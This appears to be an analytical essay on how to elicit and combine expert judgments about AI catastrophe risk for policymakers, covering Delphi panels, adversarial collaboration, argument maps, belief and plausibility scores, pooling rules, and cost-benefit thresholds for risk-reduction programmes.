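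The 2023 collaboration did best and had the fewest participants. The podcast study sorted disputes most thoroughly, but the people involved never got to check the results. A Delphi team could combine these strengths with fairly little extra work by sending each camp a page describing its position to correct, and by adding a question to the final round about what would change the panellist's mind. None of the Delphi studies did either.

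The last column needs careful reading, because a map can be accurate and useful even if no participant changes their answer. People may also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the argument. But the lack of movement in 2023 may point to a problem with the maps. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how far views on AI risk rest on explicit arguments, and how far on worldviews that people find hard to put into words or on motives that have little to do with evidence. If the written reasons are mostly justifications for views people already held, a map of them will be a poor guide to what would change those views. The 2023 participants gave this worry some support by rating a change of mind among people they trusted as more informative than almost any event.

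Maps can also mislead by hiding how many experts hold each view. A map that shows one argument for industry self-regulation and one against it makes opinion look evenly split, but 80% of the 2024 European panel rejected self-regulation and 10% favoured it. In *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022) propose giving policymakers a map and a poll together, so that they can see both the arguments and how many specialists accept them. Researchers would extract the arguments from the published literature, join them into a map and ask the main proponents of each theory for corrections. A much wider group of scientists would then rate the theories and the individual arguments. The poll would follow the example of a well-known panel of economists run from Chicago, which publishes each member's answer along with the totals.

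Hahn and colleagues have only tried making the maps. They mapped four papers on whether people understand "40 out of 100" more easily than 40%, and found that even this small job involved many judgement calls. Different analysts can find different structures in the same text, and no rule determines how much detail to include. To limit their own influence, they copied the papers' wording instead of paraphrasing it and mostly used a generic "supports" link. A map therefore depends on its maker's choices, much as an average depends on the formula. With a map, unlike an average, a reader can check the result against the original papers, though this could take a week.

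Readers may also trust whichever side writes more. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examines a forecasting tournament in which the organisers showed selected rationales to other forecasters as tips. Those rationales averaged 133 words, against 60 in the study's main sample, and contained more of the reasoning patterns the study counted. The forecasts that came with them were about as accurate as the rest. This comparison of two samples doesn't show that good reasons are worthless, but a minister shouldn't treat a long, well-organised case as evidence of an accurate forecast.

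### Can adversarial collaboration resolve what a Delphi can't?

Saeri and colleagues suggest that methods such as adversarial collaboration "may resolve disagreements the Delphi method could not". The 2023 result is discouraging, since eight weeks of discussion did little to close the gap. The Delphi panel disagreed most sharply about the chance of catastrophe from risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and the 2023 participants hardly changed their views on similar questions.

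There is some reason to expect a better result from the Delphi panel. The 2023 researchers recruited people with opposed views, whereas the panel probably includes many in between, who may be easier to persuade. Its forecasts also run only to 2030. Current evidence is more informative about that date than about 2100, and any questions left unresolved will have answers fairly soon.

A collaboration would probably help most with disputes caused by unclear survey questions, such as whether to add up financial losses over five years, or whose welfare the AI welfare question was about. Two panellists could discover in one video call that they had read a question differently.

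Some disputes about responsibility would suit the kind of joint study that rival psychologists run. For example, the panellist who blamed cloud companies' prices for biased AI could work with a doubter to find out whether cheaper tools would lead more companies to check for bias. If both accepted the answer and still disagreed about who should pay, they would know that their remaining disagreement was about values.

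The suggestion is good for many of the panel's smaller disputes, but I doubt it would work for the largest. Spending eight weeks on each of 24 risks would be very expensive in any case. The researchers could use the public data to pick two or three risks with the widest spread of answers, and start with an hour's conversation between people at opposite ends of the range.

### Does sharing reasons make the answers more accurate?

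A policymaker who wanted only a forecast would still have a good case for paying for panellists to exchange reasons if the exchange made the forecast more accurate. The older evidence on Delphi is fairly encouraging. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, reports that a review by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright found Delphi groups superior to plain statistical averages in 12 of 14 studies. Most of this research concerned short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. According to *BARD* (2020), which describes a Delphi-style method for building a shared model of an argument, nobody had previously tested Delphi on complex reasoning problems. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, an earlier review by Rowe and Wright, warns that laboratory versions differ in important ways from the original idea, for instance in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they get,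 and suggests that a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing reasons, though, because Delphi panellists also see one another's numbers and get time to reconsider. An experiment that Rowe, Wright and a colleague published in 2005 comes closer. According to the summary in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), statistical feedback and arguments each improved accuracy compared with no feedback. That doesn't establish that arguments improve accuracy more than a plain median does.

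Fish et al. (2020) asked people in three medical Delphi surveys why they had changed their scores. The most common reason, given in 482 responses, was having time to reflect. Another 424 responses described learning from other people, including 291 that cited seeing other participants' scores. These self-reported reasons may be wrong, but they fit RAND's early finding that a control group changed its answers about as much as a group that got feedback. Meijering and Tobi (2016) ran an experiment with real experts, giving some both statistics and rationales and others only rationales. It measured drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement, but not accuracy.

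The most direct recent test of whether people can use reasons well is less encouraging. Bolger and colleagues recruited 252 people online and asked each of them ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. Participants then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, and two thirds of these answers always contradicted their own. They could then revise. They changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and roughly as many changes were for the worse as for the better. Larger groups and more varied reasons made no significant difference to accuracy. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but their answers didn't improve more.

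The design made improvement difficult. In an ordinary Delphi on an easy question, most people are right, and the rest can improve by joining them. Here a participant who started with the right answer saw a majority for the wrong one, so following the majority didn't help. To improve, participants had to tell good reasons from bad, and it seems they couldn't. But they were not experts, and the reasons came from other members of the public, so better arguments might have had more effect.

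Discussing a question may improve estimates more than reading other people's written reasons. *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, by Stafford, discusses a 2018 experiment in which the average of the conclusions of a few small groups that had debated the questions was more accurate than the average of a very large crowd. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), work groups forecast sales using four methods, including Delphi and one in which the group chose a member to decide. All four were more accurate than the average of the members' earlier forecasts. Because letting one member decide also improved accuracy, the study is weak evidence that written reasons caused the improvement.

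*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested deliberation with AI models as the panellists. Groups of three models answered 202 forecasting questions, saw one another's forecasts and reasons together, as in most Delphis, and then answered again. When the three were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 and all had the same background information, their error fell by about 4% (p = 0.017). When the three were copies of one model, the exchange brought no benefit. The study made four such comparisons without correcting for their number, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, so even the 4% improvement is uncertain. It does fit the sensible idea that an exchange helps only if the members think differently.

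No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether sharing reasons improves Delphi forecasts about AI. The 272-expert Delphi had no comparison group, and most of its questions run to 2030. LEAP is well placed to run the test because many of its questions resolve within a year or two. It could send half of its experts the panel's median and the other half the median with the best reasons on each side, ask everyone to answer again, and score the answers when the questions resolve. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that extra rounds take time and that more people drop out.

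### Nobody has tested maps against averages

There also appears to be no experiment, on AI or anything else, that compares the decisions of people given an argument map with those of people given an average. The nearest studies compare a map with other ways of presenting an argument. Cullen and Sharma randomly assigned people to see an argument about the US-Mexico border wall as either a map or prose. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues tested software that lays out an argument's claims and evidence for intelligence analysts. They noted that no controlled research had shown that this format helped people evaluate or communicate arguments.

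*Extending Argument Maps To Provide Decision Support For Rulemaking* cites a survey in which policymakers and specialists in online participation were generally positive about one mapping tool, though some found it hard to learn. Their approval is weak evidence that the tool improves decisions.

Researchers running an experiment would have to define a better decision, which is hard if the subject is extinction. They could use past disputes that have known outcomes but that the participants don't recognise. They could give officials an average, a map or both, ask them to divide a budget, and then reveal new evidence and let them revise it. If a map has the advantage its supporters expect, the advantage should show up more in the revised budget than in the first, because officials with a map would know which side's case the evidence had weakened.

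### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

A middle course is to ask each expert for more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

Lohn explains the idea with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. If asked for the probability of rolling a star, they might say 1/3, since one of the three known faces has a star. But they can be sure of a star on only one of the six faces, so their *belief* is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, represents the three faces they haven't seen.

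For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. Belief is the first of these, and plausibility is everything except the second. Lohn calculates the probability as

evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

and uses invented numbers to show that a sceptic and a concerned expert could have the same belief.

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
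|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

These two experts give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, but they agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree about the case against it. A minister who knew that would ask the sceptic for the evidence against catastrophe, rather than ask for another presentation of the dangers. Lohn doesn't think the real groups differed in this way. Judging by their stated reasons, the concerned thought the evidence for catastrophe was strong and the sceptics thought the evidence against it was strong, although nobody asked them in these terms.

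The numbers in the table depend heavily on the formula, which leaves ignorance out. In a footnote, Lohn also describes ignorance as having the effect of a 50% starting probability. If ignorance were split evenly between the two outcomes, the sceptic's probability would be 25% and the concerned expert's 50%, so the same answers would differ by a factor of two instead of 250.

The problem of the two averages recurs when experts' beliefs are combined. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% confident in catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because both contribute evidence for catastrophe and neither contributes evidence against it. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the weight is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 that both experts support it and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 that both oppose it. The remaining 0.29 is conflict.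 One standard rule discards the conflict and rescales, giving a belief of 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 4.2%. Another treats the conflict as ignorance, giving a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

These rules treat the experts as independent witnesses, but AI experts have mostly read the same arguments. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for that situation. For a yes-or-no question where no probability is set aside for ignorance, this is the geometric mean of odds, which would give 17.4%. Its real advantage over averaging is that the result is the same whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Lohn says the advantage is that the order in which experts join the pool doesn't matter, but that isn't quite right, since pooling two experts equally and then pooling the result equally with a third gives the third extra weight under either method.

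Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange results, that experts have more practice at giving probabilities, and that all these numbers are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". A plausibility of 99.85% is also easy to misread as near certainty of disaster. It means only that there is almost no evidence against one, which is also true of many things that nobody has looked into. The two extra questions are still worth asking because they take a minute and the answers are useful even before anybody combines them.

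### When the disagreement leaves the decision unchanged

Some of the 2023 sceptics thought the argument over probabilities mattered less than it seemed, because even a low estimate called for a strong policy response. One said, "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Whether they are right depends on what the policy costs. The table shows the most that a programme would be worth on each estimate of the risk, again assuming that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth and that the loss is valued at $100 trillion.

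| Estimate | Risk | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.12% | $12 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | $170 billion |
| Simple mean | 10% | $1 trillion |
| Concerned group's median | 20% | $2 trillion |

Both camps should support the programme if it costs $5 billion and reject it if it costs $3 trillion, so in either case the minister doesn't need to know who is right. The disagreement matters only between those two costs, though that is a wide range. At $500 billion, the right decision also depends on which average the minister uses.

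A higher value for the loss strengthens these sceptics' argument. A hundred trillion dollars is a low value for human extinction, and if the loss were valued at a hundred times that, even the median sceptic should pay up to $1.2 trillion for the programme. However, the calculation assumes that both camps expect the programme to work equally well. A sceptic who thinks AI is unlikely to seek power may also expect research on preventing power-seeking to achieve little.

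Some policies also have drawbacks besides expense, and the size of the risk can determine whether they are worth adopting. Putting the most powerful chips in a few supervised centres might reduce the danger from rogue AI while giving whoever runs the centres a great deal of power. Someone who puts the risk from rogue AI at 20% may accept that trade, but someone who puts it at 0.12% probably shouldn't. A long pause in AI development involves a similar trade-off because it would delay any medical benefits.

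Many decisions don't depend on resolving the disagreement about extinction. The XPT's superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of a small extra budget. A minister doesn't need an estimate for 2100 to decide whether the EU's AI Office has enough staff to enforce an existing law. Both sides in 2023 expected to learn something from independent tests for dangerous abilities. These tests cost very little compared with the figures in the table, so a government could justify funding them under either side's estimates.
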